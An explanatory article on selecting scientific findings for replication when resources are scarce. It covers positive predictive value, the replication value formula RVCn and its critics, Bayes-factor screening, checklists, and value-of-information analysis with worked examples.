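# Choosing which scientific findings to replicate when few can be checked

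## Why must replication targets be chosen?

Replication means testing an earlier scientific finding with new data. Scientists rely on it to catch findings that arose from chance, error or fraud. It became a subject of public debate in the 2010s, when psychologists repeated several well-known experiments and did not get the original results. Researchers in economics, cancer biology and other fields have since run similar projects. In all these fields, published findings far outnumber the replications that researchers have the people, time or money to carry out, so somebody has to decide which findings to test again. Researchers disagree about how to make that decision, and some doubt that it needs a method at all.

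### Claims and ways of checking them

Suppose a school class grows salt crystals in twenty jars, ten in a warm room and ten in a cool one, and weighs the largest crystal in each jar after two weeks. The class concludes that crystals grow larger in the cool room. That conclusion is a claim, or finding, which is a single empirical statement that a study puts forward. A pupil who recalculates the two averages from the class's notebook is doing a reproduction, which means running the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. If she leaves out a jar that somebody knocked over, or compares medians instead of averages, she is doing a robustness check, which means analysing the same data in another reasonable way to see whether the conclusion holds. A replication requires new data, so a second class would have to repeat the experiment with twenty new jars.

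These meanings match those in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that has led several of the largest replication projects. The Center concedes there that its own usage had been muddled, since some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and so were replications. The distinction matters because the class may have done its sums correctly but put more salt in the cool jars. The numbers would then reproduce perfectly, but the finding would probably not replicate.

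In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021) adopt a definition from Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington: a study is a replication of a claim if a consistent result would raise confidence in the claim and an inconsistent result would lower it. They therefore consider only close replications, which follow the original methods as faithfully as possible. Psychologists long preferred "conceptual" replications, which test the same idea with a new method or in a new setting. When a conceptual replication fails, a defender of the original claim can always blame the change of method.

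### Why a positive finding may be false

Most published claims are positive: they state that an effect exists, usually on the strength of a statistical test. Such a test sometimes comes out positive when there is no effect, and by convention researchers set it so that this happens 5% of the time. That 5% is the false-positive rate. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. The third quantity that matters is the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that were true to begin with. Together these give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true:

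$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{power} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and every study has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the true hypotheses yield 80 positive findings and the false ones yield 45. That makes 36% of the 125 positive findings false, even though every researcher kept to the conventional 5% threshold.

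The PPV changes a good deal with the inputs. It rises to 94% if half of the hypotheses are true, and falls to 44% if the base rate stays at 10% but power drops to 35%. The false-positive rate stays at 5% only if researchers plan one test and report it whatever the outcome, and Isager and colleagues cite evidence that practices that raise the rate may be fairly common. If the true rate were 20%, the PPV in the example would be 31%. Nobody knows the base rate in a real field either, so the formula is more useful for showing how the PPV depends on its inputs than for estimating the PPV of an actual literature.

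Journal readers also see few of the tests that researchers run. In the example, only an eighth of all tests came out positive, but *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) estimated that about 90% of all the outcomes its teams could identify in 200 papers were statistically significant.

### What one replication can do

A replication is another study with its own power and false-positive rate, so the same arithmetic applies, now starting from 64%. If a replication with 90% power succeeds, the probability that the claim is true rises from 64% to 97%. If it fails, the probability drops to 16%. Either result changes the probability substantially but leaves some doubt about whether the claim is true.

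Those figures assume that the second team did everything right. *A Psychologist Explains Replication and Why It's Not the Same as Reproducibility* (Social Science Space, 2025) gives the example of a team whose crystals fail to grow and who cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or somebody forgot the salt. Suppose that one replication in five goes wrong like this and finds nothing, whether or not the claim is true. After a failed replication, the claim then has a 34% chance of being true, about twice the figure that assumes no mistakes.

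Some mistakes in a replication are easy to recognise, but in other cases it is unclear how to repeat the study correctly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus the original claim was about. If the team chooses wrongly and the replication fails, the failure has little bearing on that claim.

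The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of studies. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a handbook chapter from a network that teaches open research practices, calculates that ten studies of a true hypothesis, each with 90% power, will all succeed only about 35% of the time. A paper that reports ten successes out of ten is therefore a little suspicious unless its studies were very powerful. Likewise, a project that replicates ten true claims at 90% power has about a 65% chance of at least one failure.

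The Open Science Collaboration ran a large replication project in psychology. Lakens, in *Replication Studies*, quotes its conclusion: "how many of the effects have we established are true? Zero." The Collaboration also said it had established zero effects as false. Its replications had added to the existing evidence. A contested claim may therefore need two or three replications, and each uses money that could have gone to replicating another claim.

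### How scarce replications are

FORRT's handbook treats replicating every published finding as impossible. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025) observe in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* that the literature grows exponentially while replication stays uncommon. Feldman writes in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability* that replications are still "very rare".

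One of the best-resourced attempts so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA that covered social and behavioural papers from 2009 to 2018. Its staff extracted claims from 3,900 papers in well-known journals and made 1,500 of those papers eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, of which about half replicated. The 164 papers were 11% of the eligible papers and 4% of the larger pool, which was itself only a sample of what those journals had published. The teams faced ordinary limits on feasibility, resources, and the availability of interested people with the right expertise.

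A good replication also tends to cost more than the study it tests. According to FORRT, it often needs a sample several times the size of the original. The SCORE results show why, with a median effect that was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. By the standard sample-size formula, a team that wants 90% power needs about 165 participants to detect a correlation of 0.25 and about 1,050 to detect one of 0.10. A team that suspects the published effect is exaggerated, which is often the reason for replicating it, has to plan for a sample nearer the larger number. The extra participants add a modest amount to the cost of an online survey, but in a field study that follows children for years, they may cost more than any grant will cover.

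### Three goals that pull apart

A funder that can pay for only 20 replications in a field with 2,000 recent findings has to choose which findings to check. People replicate for different reasons, and a good target for one can be a poor target for another.

A funder may want to settle particular claims, at least enough for someone to act on them. It should then look for findings that are in real doubt and on which a lot depends. An important finding is a poor target if there is little doubt about it. Isager and colleagues mention the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Hundreds of psychology classes replicate it every year, so twenty more direct replications would teach us almost nothing about whether it exists. A doubtful finding that nobody uses is also a poor target.

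If the funder instead wants to estimate how reliable the field is, the individual findings hardly matter and it should choose the 20 at random. FORRT's handbook calls this the top-down approach, in which the decision to replicate comes before the choice of studies, and notes that practical constraints usually make the sample somewhat less random. Hand-picking removes the randomness entirely, and individual replicators tend to choose findings they doubt or find surprising, so the success rate across their studies is a poor guide to the field's. Twenty random replications would estimate the field's replication rate to within about 22 percentage points either way, and 100 would narrow that to about 10, almost regardless of whether the field holds 2,000 findings or 200,000. To settle claims, however, the funder needs a separate replication for each one.

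Deterrence works differently because it aims to change what researchers do before they publish. It depends on how likely they think a check is when they design a study and write it up. If the funder is known to pick highly cited papers, a researcher who expects few citations can feel safe. A random draw gives each of the 2,000 findings a 1% chance of being checked. Whether that would make anyone more careful depends on what happens to researchers whose work fails to replicate, and on how often sound work fails as well. Replicating a ten-year-old paper can help settle its claim, but it deters only if today's researchers expect their own work to be treated the same way.

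Choosing studies by lottery works well for estimating the replication rate and for deterrence, but it wastes most of the budget if the aim is to settle important claims. A funder can compromise by giving important findings better odds in the draw and correcting for the unequal odds when it computes the replication rate, but it cannot fully achieve all three aims with the same 20 studies.

### Whether selection needs rules at all

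Some researchers would leave the choice to whoever does the work. In *Making Replication Mainstream* (2018), the psychologists Rolf Zwaan, Alexander Etz, Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan argued that replication should become a normal part of their discipline. Several commentators objected that they had not addressed what to replicate. Coles and colleagues wanted a cost-benefit analysis. Hardwicke, Tessler, Peloquin and Frank proposed a Bayesian framework, in which one starts from how probable a claim already is and asks what a replication would add. Kühberger and Schulte-Mecklenbeck suggested selecting studies at random. Zwaan and his co-authors replied that they saw no need for special rules and doubted that such rules were desirable. They thought personal interest and methodological expertise should guide the choice of replications, as they do the choice of original research.

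The case for letting researchers choose what to replicate rests on more than academic freedom. A team that knows the method and cares about the question is less likely to leave out an essential step, and a botched replication of an important claim may be less useful than a competent replication of a minor one. It is also fair to ask why researchers should have to justify their choice of replications but not of original studies. A reader commenting on *The Costs and Benefits of Replications* (Lakens, 2018) pointed out that original studies often go ahead because a graduate student finds the topic interesting and participants are available.

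Isager and colleagues accept that personal interest can play some part in choosing what to replicate, but they think it is a weak basis for the whole system. Journals reward replications less than original work, and researchers have even less reason to start one if they can't tell whether an editor will consider it worthwhile. Some researchers have no strong preference and would like to do the most useful study available. Funders and editors also have to turn proposals away. The Dutch research council NWO, for example, could support only about one in ten applications for replication grants.

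In a 2018 post, Lakens, a co-author of that paper, argues that anyone with limited resources is already making these choices, if only implicitly. Critics who object that replication is "too costly" in some areas are weighing costs against benefits without stating either. He points to the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists built two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, so that independent teams could check each other's results, and judged the enormous expense worthwhile. Whether a replication is too costly therefore depends on the value of the answer as well as the expense.

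The two sides are partly talking about different people. Zwaan and his co-authors' argument works well for a researcher who spends her own time on a question she knows well, but not for a funder. A council that rejects nine proposals in ten is applying some rule, whether or not it has written one down, and if the money is public, rejected applicants and taxpayers can reasonably ask what the rule was. In the 2025 paper, Isager and colleagues ask that anyone who proposes a selection strategy state its goal and explain how the chosen indicators relate to that goal, because otherwise nobody can test whether the strategy works. They do not claim that a single set of rules would suit everyone.

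## How can the value of a replication be put into a formula?

A funder that wants to settle particular claims looks for findings that are both valuable and uncertain. Most candidates are a little of each, so the funder needs a way to trade value against uncertainty. In *Deciding What to Replicate* (2023), Isager and colleagues derive a formula for this from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. In 2025, three of them published a version that anyone can compute from a paper's citation count and sample size. Critics tend to accept that value and uncertainty both belong in the formula. Most of the objections, in ten commentaries, are to measuring them by citations and sample size.

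### From expected utility to replication value

Every claim in the model has a value, V, which measures how much it would be worth to know for certain whether the claim is true. V starts at zero and has no upper limit. Uncertainty, U, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if we are sure that the claim is true, and also if we are sure that it is false. It reaches 1 when we think the claim is as likely to be true as false. The paper leaves open how to measure U, but one of its examples starts from a probability P and converts it like this:

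$$U = 1 - 2\,|0.5 - P|$$

A claim with an 80% chance of being true then has an uncertainty of 0.4, and so does a claim with a 20% chance.

The expected utility of a claim is the use we can expect to get from it at our present state of knowledge. The model defines it as value times certainty, or V × (1 − U). If we were certain whether smoking causes cancer, the claim would have its full value. If we had no idea, its expected utility would be zero, however much the question mattered. A replication moves uncertainty from one level to another, and the gain is the difference in expected utility:

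$$\text{gain} = V(1 - U_{\text{after}}) - V(1 - U_{\text{before}}) = V(U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})$$

Nobody knows the uncertainty after a replication until the replication is over, so this equation cannot yet guide the choice. Isager and colleagues therefore work out the largest possible gain. If replications went on until no doubt remained, the final uncertainty would be zero, which leaves the replication value (RV):

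$$\text{RV} = V \times U_{\text{before}}$$

Decision analysts already had a name for this quantity, the expected value of perfect information.

A single replication is expected to gain less than the full replication value because it leaves some uncertainty. In the earlier example, a positive finding with a 64% chance of being true has an uncertainty of 0.72. A replication with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate would cut this to 0.06 if it succeeded and 0.32 if it failed, or 0.16 on average. The expected gain is therefore about 0.56V, compared with a replication value of 0.72V.

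### Why only the ranking counts

Since no real study removes all doubt, replication value always overstates the gain. Isager and colleagues accept this because they only want to rank claims. If the amount of doubt that a replication removes is unrelated to a claim's replication value, the overstatement adds noise to the ranking but does not bias it. However, the numbers show only the order of the claims, so a funder cannot conclude that a claim with an RV of 4 deserves replication twice as much as a claim with an RV of 2.

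That condition can fail. Suppose claim A has a value of 10 and a 90% chance of being true, while claim B has a value of 2 and a 64% chance. Their replication values are 2.0 and 1.44, so A ranks first. But one replication of the quality just described would gain only 0.1 for A and 1.1 for B. The gain for A is small because a success would barely change our belief in the claim, and a failure would only lower its chance of being true to 50%. With two replications of each claim, the gains become 1.6 for A and 1.3 for B, so A ranks first again. Replication value is therefore a better guide for a funder that will pay for several replications of a claim than for one that will pay for only one.

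The paper gives another example, a claim that is doubtful mainly because the original study was poorly designed. A close replication would repeat the poor design and leave most of the doubt, even if the claim had the highest replication value on the list.

The model also assumes that someone has already decided to run a replication and listed the candidates. If the list contains only trivial claims, the top-ranked one will be trivial too. V is a single number, even though being wrong in one direction may be worse than being wrong in the other. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes that a drug works may do more harm than one who wrongly doubts it. The paper mentions that a fuller model could separate the two errors, but it keeps the simpler one.

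### How cost enters

If claims A, B and C have the same replication value, and the budget covers replicating either A alone or both B and C, the funder gains more by replicating B and C. In general, it should seek the largest gain for the resources used, including money, working hours and the effort of acquiring expertise. Some replications require so many resources that nobody can run them. For those that are feasible, more resources allow a larger sample or better pilot work, which leaves less uncertainty after the study. The funder then has to estimate the gain from a particular study, which decision analysts call the expected value of sample information.

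Considering cost conflicts somewhat with the rule that only the ranking counts. The example works because the three replication values are equal. If A had a higher replication value than B and also cost more, the funder would need to know how much higher, which a ranking doesn't show. Isager and colleagues leave cost out when they later discuss practical formulas.

### Eight earlier formulas

In January 2016, before the model existed, Lakens invited researchers in a blog post to propose ways of calculating replication value, and eight teams responded. According to Isager and colleagues, the proposals differed considerably in their reasoning, but each included a measure of value and a measure of uncertainty. For value, the teams used citation counts, journal impact factors or the Altmetric score, which counts mentions in news and social media. For uncertainty, they used p-values, sample sizes,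 Bayesian probabilities, whether a study's plans had been registered in advance, or errors in the reported statistics.

Replicators give similar reasons for their choices. Isager reviewed 85 published replication reports and found that 68 explained why the team had picked its target. Of those, 52 mentioned the value of the topic and 51 mentioned uncertainty about the claim. Only four mentioned low cost or feasibility, but that probably understates the influence of these factors, because replications that can't be run don't get published. In 16 reports, the team's own research interests played a part.

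Some well-known rules of thumb are special cases of the model. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty suggested in 2012 that it would be strange if nobody had tried to replicate a paper with 100 citations. This rule in effect treats all claims as equally uncertain. Choosing claims only by the strength of their evidence means assuming that they all have the same value.

Isager and colleagues (2025) explain why they did not adopt any of the earlier formulas. Some used p-values in a way that cannot distinguish strong evidence that there is no effect from weak evidence. Others needed information that is hard to collect, such as whether a claim is surprising.

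### RVCn: citations and sample size

The formula they propose instead is RVCn, where C stands for citations and n for sample size:

$$\text{RV}_{Cn} = \frac{\text{citations}}{\text{age in years} + 1} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The left-hand factor stands in for value. The paper defines value by what is at stake in decisions that rest on the claim, as when a mining company has to decide whether to believe a report of gold. It then narrows this to scientific impact, assuming that researchers usually cite a paper when they build on it. A replication can only improve future decisions, so the relevant citations are future ones, and the yearly average so far serves as a rough forecast. The added 1 prevents division by zero in a paper's first year, but it also puts young papers at a slight disadvantage. A paper that collects ten citations a year would score 7.5 after three years and 9 after nine.

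The right-hand factor is a proxy for uncertainty. The standard error of an average measures how far chance is likely to have moved it, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Published papers do not always report the standard deviation, so the formula assumes it is equal across candidates and keeps only the square root of the sample size. If other teams have already replicated the claim, n is the total sample size across all the studies.

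Three invented studies show how the two factors combine:

| Study | Citations | Age in years | Sample size | Citations ÷ (age + 1) | RVCn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory experiment | 120 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 3.16 |
| National survey | 900 | 8 | 2,500 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Pilot study | 4 | under 1 | 25 | 4 | 0.80 |

The survey scores five times as high as the memory experiment on citations. But its sample is more than 60 times as large, a factor of about eight after taking the square root, so the memory experiment ranks first. If another team replicated the experiment with 360 people, n would rise to 400 and RVCn would fall to 1.0 whether the replication succeeded or failed, even though a failure might leave the claim more doubtful than before.

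The pilot study's score depends heavily on how one measures its age. The formula treats all papers in their first year alike, but the authors suggest using exact publication dates where possible. If the pilot study came out six weeks ago, its four citations correspond to about 35 a year, and its RVCn would be about 7, the highest of the three.

Isager and colleagues propose choosing a study in four steps, rather than automatically replicating the top-ranked one. The selectors first list candidates that they have the interest and expertise to replicate, and then calculate RVCn for each. Next, they read the highest-scoring papers closely, considering cost and whether a replication would reduce doubt about the finding. Finally, they choose one or go back and read the next batch. The formula mainly saves reading time. Isager and colleagues also say that nobody should use RVCn to select studies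 until researchers have validated it further.

### A first test, and why it is weak

Nobody can observe the true gain from replicating a claim, so Isager and colleagues tested RVCn against what researchers had already chosen to replicate. If researchers tend to pick useful targets, and RVCn measures usefulness, replicated studies should score higher than others.

They calculated RVCn for 167 replicated studies, mostly in psychology, from a database called Curate Science. For comparison, they took 4,071 studies from the tables of meta-analyses in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*, which they assumed were mostly unreplicated. The median RVCn was 1.01 in the replicated group and 0.22 in the comparison group. A randomly chosen replicated study had about an 80% chance of having a higher RVCn than a randomly chosen comparison study. Both parts of the formula contributed to the difference, since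 the replicated studies were cited more often (a median of 9.25 citations a year against 2.67) and had smaller samples (a median of 57 against 113).

The difference is large, but the authors call the evidence preliminary. They counted citations in 2020, years after the replicators chose their studies, and a replication may have drawn attention to the original paper. They dropped 11,033 of the 15,104 comparison studies because they could not find the identifiers needed to look up citations. Many of the replicated studies came from one large project with a single selection procedure. The authors also had not preregistered the analysis, and they were testing their own formula.

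The main weakness, which better data would not remove, is that almost any result would have been compatible with a good formula. If the groups had scored the same, one could have concluded that RVCn is a good formula and researchers choose badly. The groups did differ, but this may be because researchers prefer famous studies with small samples and RVCn gives such studies high scores, whether or not they are the most useful ones to replicate.

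Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond RVCN* that agreement with past choices would show that RVCn describes what researchers do, but its purpose is to improve on what they do. If researchers already picked the most useful targets, nobody would need a formula. In their response to the commentaries, Isager and colleagues say that RVCn is both descriptive and prescriptive, and that they would have had reason to reconsider it if they had found that researchers ignore value and uncertainty. They concede that this may be the least severe test RVCn could have faced, and that they still do not know what a severe one would look like.

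### The commentaries and the reply

Bekkers (2025), in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, rejects both inputs to RVCn, citation count and sample size. Citations reflect importance, but also fashion, authors' standing and coercion by editors, and researchers can inflate them. A small sample may be reasonable if the researcher had grounds to expect a large effect. Bekkers would give priority to claims that would do the most practical harm if false, for instance because a policy that affects many people rests on them. Among those, he would choose claims that a replication can test more severely than the original study did, provided the original team documented its methods well enough for others to repeat them.

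Isager and colleagues reply that researchers should weigh such considerations when they read the top candidates closely, and let them override the ranking where appropriate. They also accept other measures of value. The commentator Beerdsen proposed counting references in legal documents when the question is which studies courts should be able to rely on, and they thought she gave these references too little weight, if anything. Test severity is harder to put into a formula because someone has to read each study to judge it.

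In *Replication Value Usage and its Performance for Large Sample Sizes* (2025), Bomm, Peterson and Bakker note that samples in political science and economics often run to thousands, so 1/√n is close to zero and the scores bunch together. They propose dividing by log(n + 1) instead of √n. Isager and colleagues call such variants sensible for fields with large samples, as long as a relatively small sample still counts as a reason to replicate.

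The change spreads the scores out but also gives sample size less influence on the ranking. If two studies have the same citation rate and samples of 500 and 3,000, the smaller study scores 2.45 times as high under the original formula and only 1.29 times as high under the revised one. Bomm and colleagues write that the rank order stays the same, which is true for studies with equal citation rates but not in general. With natural logarithms, the memory experiment in the table scores 5.4 and the national survey 12.8, so they swap places. The commentary's criticism was that citations dominate the score when samples are large, and the logarithm seems to make this problem worse.

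Pittelkow and colleagues see feasibility as the main omission. Researchers who have run replications told them that money, staff and expertise strongly influence the choice of what to replicate, as do flaws in the original method. Pittelkow and colleagues consider it premature to say that a formula measures replication value if it leaves out these factors. Isager and colleagues answer that RVCn is deliberately simplified, and that selectors can consider feasibility when they draw up the list and again when they read the top candidates.

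That reply works only for studies that reach the close reading. Rainey (2025), in *Use and Misuse of a Fast Approximation*, is concerned with studies the formula has already dropped. He argues that a paper with few citations may be an original experiment that nobody has followed up, so there is especially little evidence for its claim, while a heavily cited paper may have prompted dozens of related studies that support its claim indirectly. Large studies can also leave much in doubt, because some designs need enormous samples and no sample size makes up for a poor measure.

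Rainey accepts RVCn as a quick way to sort hundreds of studies, but he worries that a busy referee will reject a carefully argued replication because the original had too few citations. Feldman reports that reviewers have already cited the criterion when judging his team's replications. Isager and colleagues agree that nobody should apply the formula mindlessly, and they welcome open disagreement about what deserves replication. But in the same reply, they suggest that a journal could promise to publish any replication of its own papers whose RVCn exceeds a set value. Such a promise would reassure replicators, but the model gives no basis for choosing the threshold because its numbers are only good for ranking. A threshold also invites manipulation. The 2023 paper warned that a team set on a particular study might post links to it to raise its Altmetric score.

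Feldman thinks that any study worth publishing is worth replicating, and that choosing among studies can wait until replications are much more common. The authors disagree because so few people run replications. They think it would be a shame if those few spent their effort on claims that are minor or already fairly certain.

### Selecting by Bayes factor

Sarahanne Field and colleagues proposed a different way to screen candidates in 2019. For each one they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. A Bayes factor of 10 is fairly strong evidence for the effect, 0.1 is equally strong evidence against it, and a value near 1 is little evidence either way. The team applied this to 57 statistically significant results in the journal *Psychological Science*. They then read the studies with ambiguous evidence and judged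 their relevance, theory and methods before recommending any for replication. Pittelkow led a similar exercise with 97 results in clinical psychology in 2021.

Pittelkow and colleagues later calculated RVCn for the same studies and found that it was almost unrelated to the Bayes factors, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.12. The eight studies that Field's team had recommended had a median RVCn of 0.42, compared with 0.88 for the other 49. In the clinical set, the recommended and remaining studies both had a median of 0.40. A funder that read only the papers with the highest RVCn would have missed most of the recommended ones. These results do not show which method is better, because the recommended studies had first been filtered by Bayes factor, and eight is a small sample.

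Isager and colleagues compare two of the studies in detail. One, by Olson and colleagues, had 33 participants, 303 citations and a Bayes factor of 126. The other, by Dai and colleagues, had 213 participants, 123 citations and a Bayes factor of 0.97. Both date from 2015, so RVCn puts the Olson study ahead by about six to one. Isager and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of doubt. The Olson data leave little doubt that there is some effect, but with so few participants its size is very uncertain. With the Dai data, it is unclear whether there is an effect at all. Isager and colleagues consider it an open question which doubt should count for more.

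Their own 2023 model leans towards the second, since it defines uncertainty by the probability that a claim is true. If we give an effect a 50% chance of existing before seeing the data, a Bayes factor of 126 raises that to 99%, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.02. A factor of 0.97 implies an uncertainty of about 0.98. Multiplying these figures by citations puts the Dai study ahead by about 25 to one. The calculation takes the published statistics at face value, which is risky with 33 participants, because selective reporting can produce an impressive Bayes factor as easily as an impressive p-value. Still, the choice of uncertainty measure can reverse a ranking, even when everyone agrees to multiply value by uncertainty.

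A Bayes factor used alone as a filter does not account for how well known a claim is. It also depends on what the researcher assumes about the size of the effect if it exists, and critics object that the usual default assumption seldom matches the hypothesis people care about.

### A checklist in place of a score

Pittelkow and Field have since moved away from formulas. In *The process of replication target selection in psychology* (2023), they and their colleagues studied what psychologists consider important when choosing a target. They used a Delphi process, in which participants rate a list of items anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each round. The team listed 16 considerations, revised the list after surveying researchers who had previously selected a study to replicate, and then had a panel of experts on the subject rate it until they reached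 agreement.

The resulting checklist covers the replicators' interest in the study, their doubts about it, its impact, its methodology and the feasibility of a replication. The questions about doubt include how strong the existing evidence is, and those about feasibility include whether the team has the necessary resources and experience. The team records its reasons in writing so that a funder or reader can judge them, and does not combine its answers into a score.

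Isager and colleagues consider checklists useful for recording a choice, but say that a formula also helps in making the choice. The difference matters most when there are many candidates. A team can work through the checklist for five possible targets in an afternoon or two, but a funder with 2,000 has to shorten the list by some quicker method first.

### A trial on brain-imaging studies

In *Exploring a formal approach to selecting studies for replication*, Isager, Lakens and colleagues (2023) tried using a formula to choose studies in social neuroscience, where researchers scan people's brains while they think about or deal with other people. Replications are badly needed in this field because samples are small, but they are hard to pay for because scanning is expensive. The team started with 7,413 articles and removed those it could not feasibly replicate, leaving 2,268. It drew 1,500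 of these at random, discarded the studies that did not belong, and ranked the remaining 1,358 by RVCn.

The numbers were practical to collect. Citation counts from different databases correlated closely (above 0.94), and when three people independently recorded the sample sizes of 250 studies, all three agreed exactly on 77% of them. The team had also hoped to record the statistical results behind each paper's main claim, but gave up because it often could not tell which of many tests the claim was based on. Without those results, it could not calculate Bayes factors for comparison.

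The top of the ranking depended on how value was measured. When the team replaced ordinary citations with Altmetric scores, only two studies stayed in the top ten. Adjusting citations for the average in each subfield also kept only two, even though the adjusted and unadjusted rankings were fairly similar overall. Similarity further down the list is of little use to a funder that replicates only the top ten.

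Two of the researchers then looked closely at 44 studies from the top and bottom of the rankings. About a quarter had been included or recorded in error. Eight were not social neuroscience, two were listed with the wrong sample size, one used a different kind of imaging, and one was half of a study that the team had mistakenly split in two. Errors may be less common in the middle of the list, since a wrong number tends to move a study towards one end. Many of the highest-ranked studies had also measured each participant many times, which can make results from a small sample quite precise, so their scores overstated how uncertain their findings were. One article seemed to be cited mainly for the literature review it contained.

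Isager and colleagues conclude that their attempt did not succeed. They advise others to start with a smaller and more uniform set of studies on a topic they know well, and to correct the sample size for repeated measurements. But an expert could read much of a set that small, so the formula would save less work.

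## What does value-of-information analysis add?

Replication value ranks claims. Value-of-information analysis also assesses whether a particular replication is worth its cost and whether anyone would act differently after seeing the result. The analyst starts with a decision and works out how much better it would turn out, on average, with more evidence. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed much of the mathematics at Harvard around 1960 for use in business. Since the 1990s, Karl Claxton and other health economists have used it to judge which medical research is worth funding.

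### The value of knowing for certain

Suppose a ministry is considering a policy that works only if a claim is true. Adopting the policy gains 100 if the claim is true and loses 60 if it is false, and rejecting it gains and loses nothing. The ministry thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true. Adoption has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36, so the ministry should adopt the policy. If it could learn the truth first, it would adopt only when the claim was true, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The difference of 24 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It equals the 40% chance that adoption is a mistake multiplied by the loss of 60 from that mistake.

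Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, give the general formula:

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_t B(t,\theta)\right] - \max_t E_\theta\left[B(t,\theta)\right]$$

Here B(t, θ) is the net benefit of choosing option t when the facts are θ, and E is the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by probability. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best option. In the second, she picks the option that is best on average, without learning the facts first.

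Replication value is proportional to EVPI if uncertainty is measured as in Isager and colleagues' example and wrongly adopting a policy loses as much as wrongly rejecting it. In the ministry's case, a wrong rejection forgoes 100 and a wrong adoption loses 60, so it should adopt the policy whenever the claim has more than a 37.5% chance of being true. EVPI is highest at that break-even point, where it reaches 37.5, and falls to 30 at 50%, where the claim itself is most uncertain. EVPI depends on doubt about the decision, which Claxton and his co-authors point out can be small even when there is plenty of doubt about the facts. For example, a treatment that looks like very good value may still be good value at every plausible estimate of its costs and effects, even if those estimates vary widely.

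No study can be worth more than perfect information, so if a replication would cost more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the funder can drop it without further calculation.

### The value of one replication

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the corresponding figure for one imperfect study. If x stands for the study's result,

$$\text{EVSI} = E_x\left[\max_t E_{\theta \mid x}\, B(t,\theta)\right] - \max_t E_\theta\left[B(t,\theta)\right]$$

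The decision-maker now sees the result, updates her beliefs and picks the option that looks best. Suppose the ministry can commission a replication with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It works out the EVSI as follows:

- The replication succeeds with a probability of 56%, made up of 54% in which the claim is true and 2% in which it is false. The ministry adopts, which contributes 0.54 × 100 − 0.02 × 60 = 52.8 to the expected payoff.
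- It fails with a probability of 44%, made up of 6% in which the claim is true and 38% in which it is false. The claim now has only a 14% chance of being true, so the ministry rejects the policy and this branch contributes nothing.

The expected payoff rises from 36 to 52.8, so the EVSI is 16.8. All of the gain comes from the failures, because a success would not change what the ministry does.

Suppose instead that the ministry starts out 95% sure of the claim. EVPI is then 0.05 × 60 = 3. A failed replication would lower the probability to 67%, still well above the 37.5% threshold, so the ministry would adopt the policy whatever the result, and the EVSI is zero. Value times uncertainty is still positive and can be large. If the policy affected 20 times as many people, its EVPI would be 60, compared with 24 in the original example. A funder ranking by EVPI or replication value would put this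 claim first and pay for a study that could not change the decision.

A study of the same claim with 99% power would have an EVSI of 1.9, because a failed replication would lower the probability that the claim is true from 95% to 17% and lead the ministry to reject the policy. EVSI therefore depends on both the claim and the study design, so readers can't work it out from the original paper alone.

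### Subtracting the cost

The expected net benefit of sampling is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) minus the cost of the study. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), the first of two reports from a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, includes in that cost both research spending and what participants lose if taking part means they miss the better treatment.

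Net benefit can help to choose the size of a study as well as its target. Return to the ministry that is 60% sure, and suppose that a replication with 90% power costs 8 in the same units as the payoffs, and that cost rises in proportion to the number of participants. The standard sample-size formula then gives these figures:

| Power | Relative sample size | Cost | EVSI | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
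| 80% | 75 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 100 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.8 |
| 95% | 124 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 175 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 8.2 |

The ministry does best with a study that has 95% power. A study with the conventional 80% power would cost 3.9 less but reduce the value of the decision by 9. If the stakes were higher, a larger study would be worthwhile.

In a 2018 post, Lakens challenged researchers who consider direct replication inefficient to name the probability of a claim being false at which replicating it would become efficient. For the ministry, the replication with 90% power is worth its cost of 8 if the claim's chance of being true is between about 12% and 73%. Outside that range, the ministry should act on what it already believes.

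### People, years and delay

The result of a replication can inform every similar decision made after it. Claxton and his co-authors therefore calculate the value for one patient and multiply it by the number of patients who will face the choice while the information stays useful, giving somewhat less weight to future patients. If the ministry's payoffs are in pounds per person, the policy applies to 10,000 people a year, and the decision will stand for ten years, the EVSI of £16.80 per person comes to about £1.48 million at a discount rate of 3% a year. If the replication takes two years, people affected in those years get no benefit from it, and the total drops to about £1.14 million.

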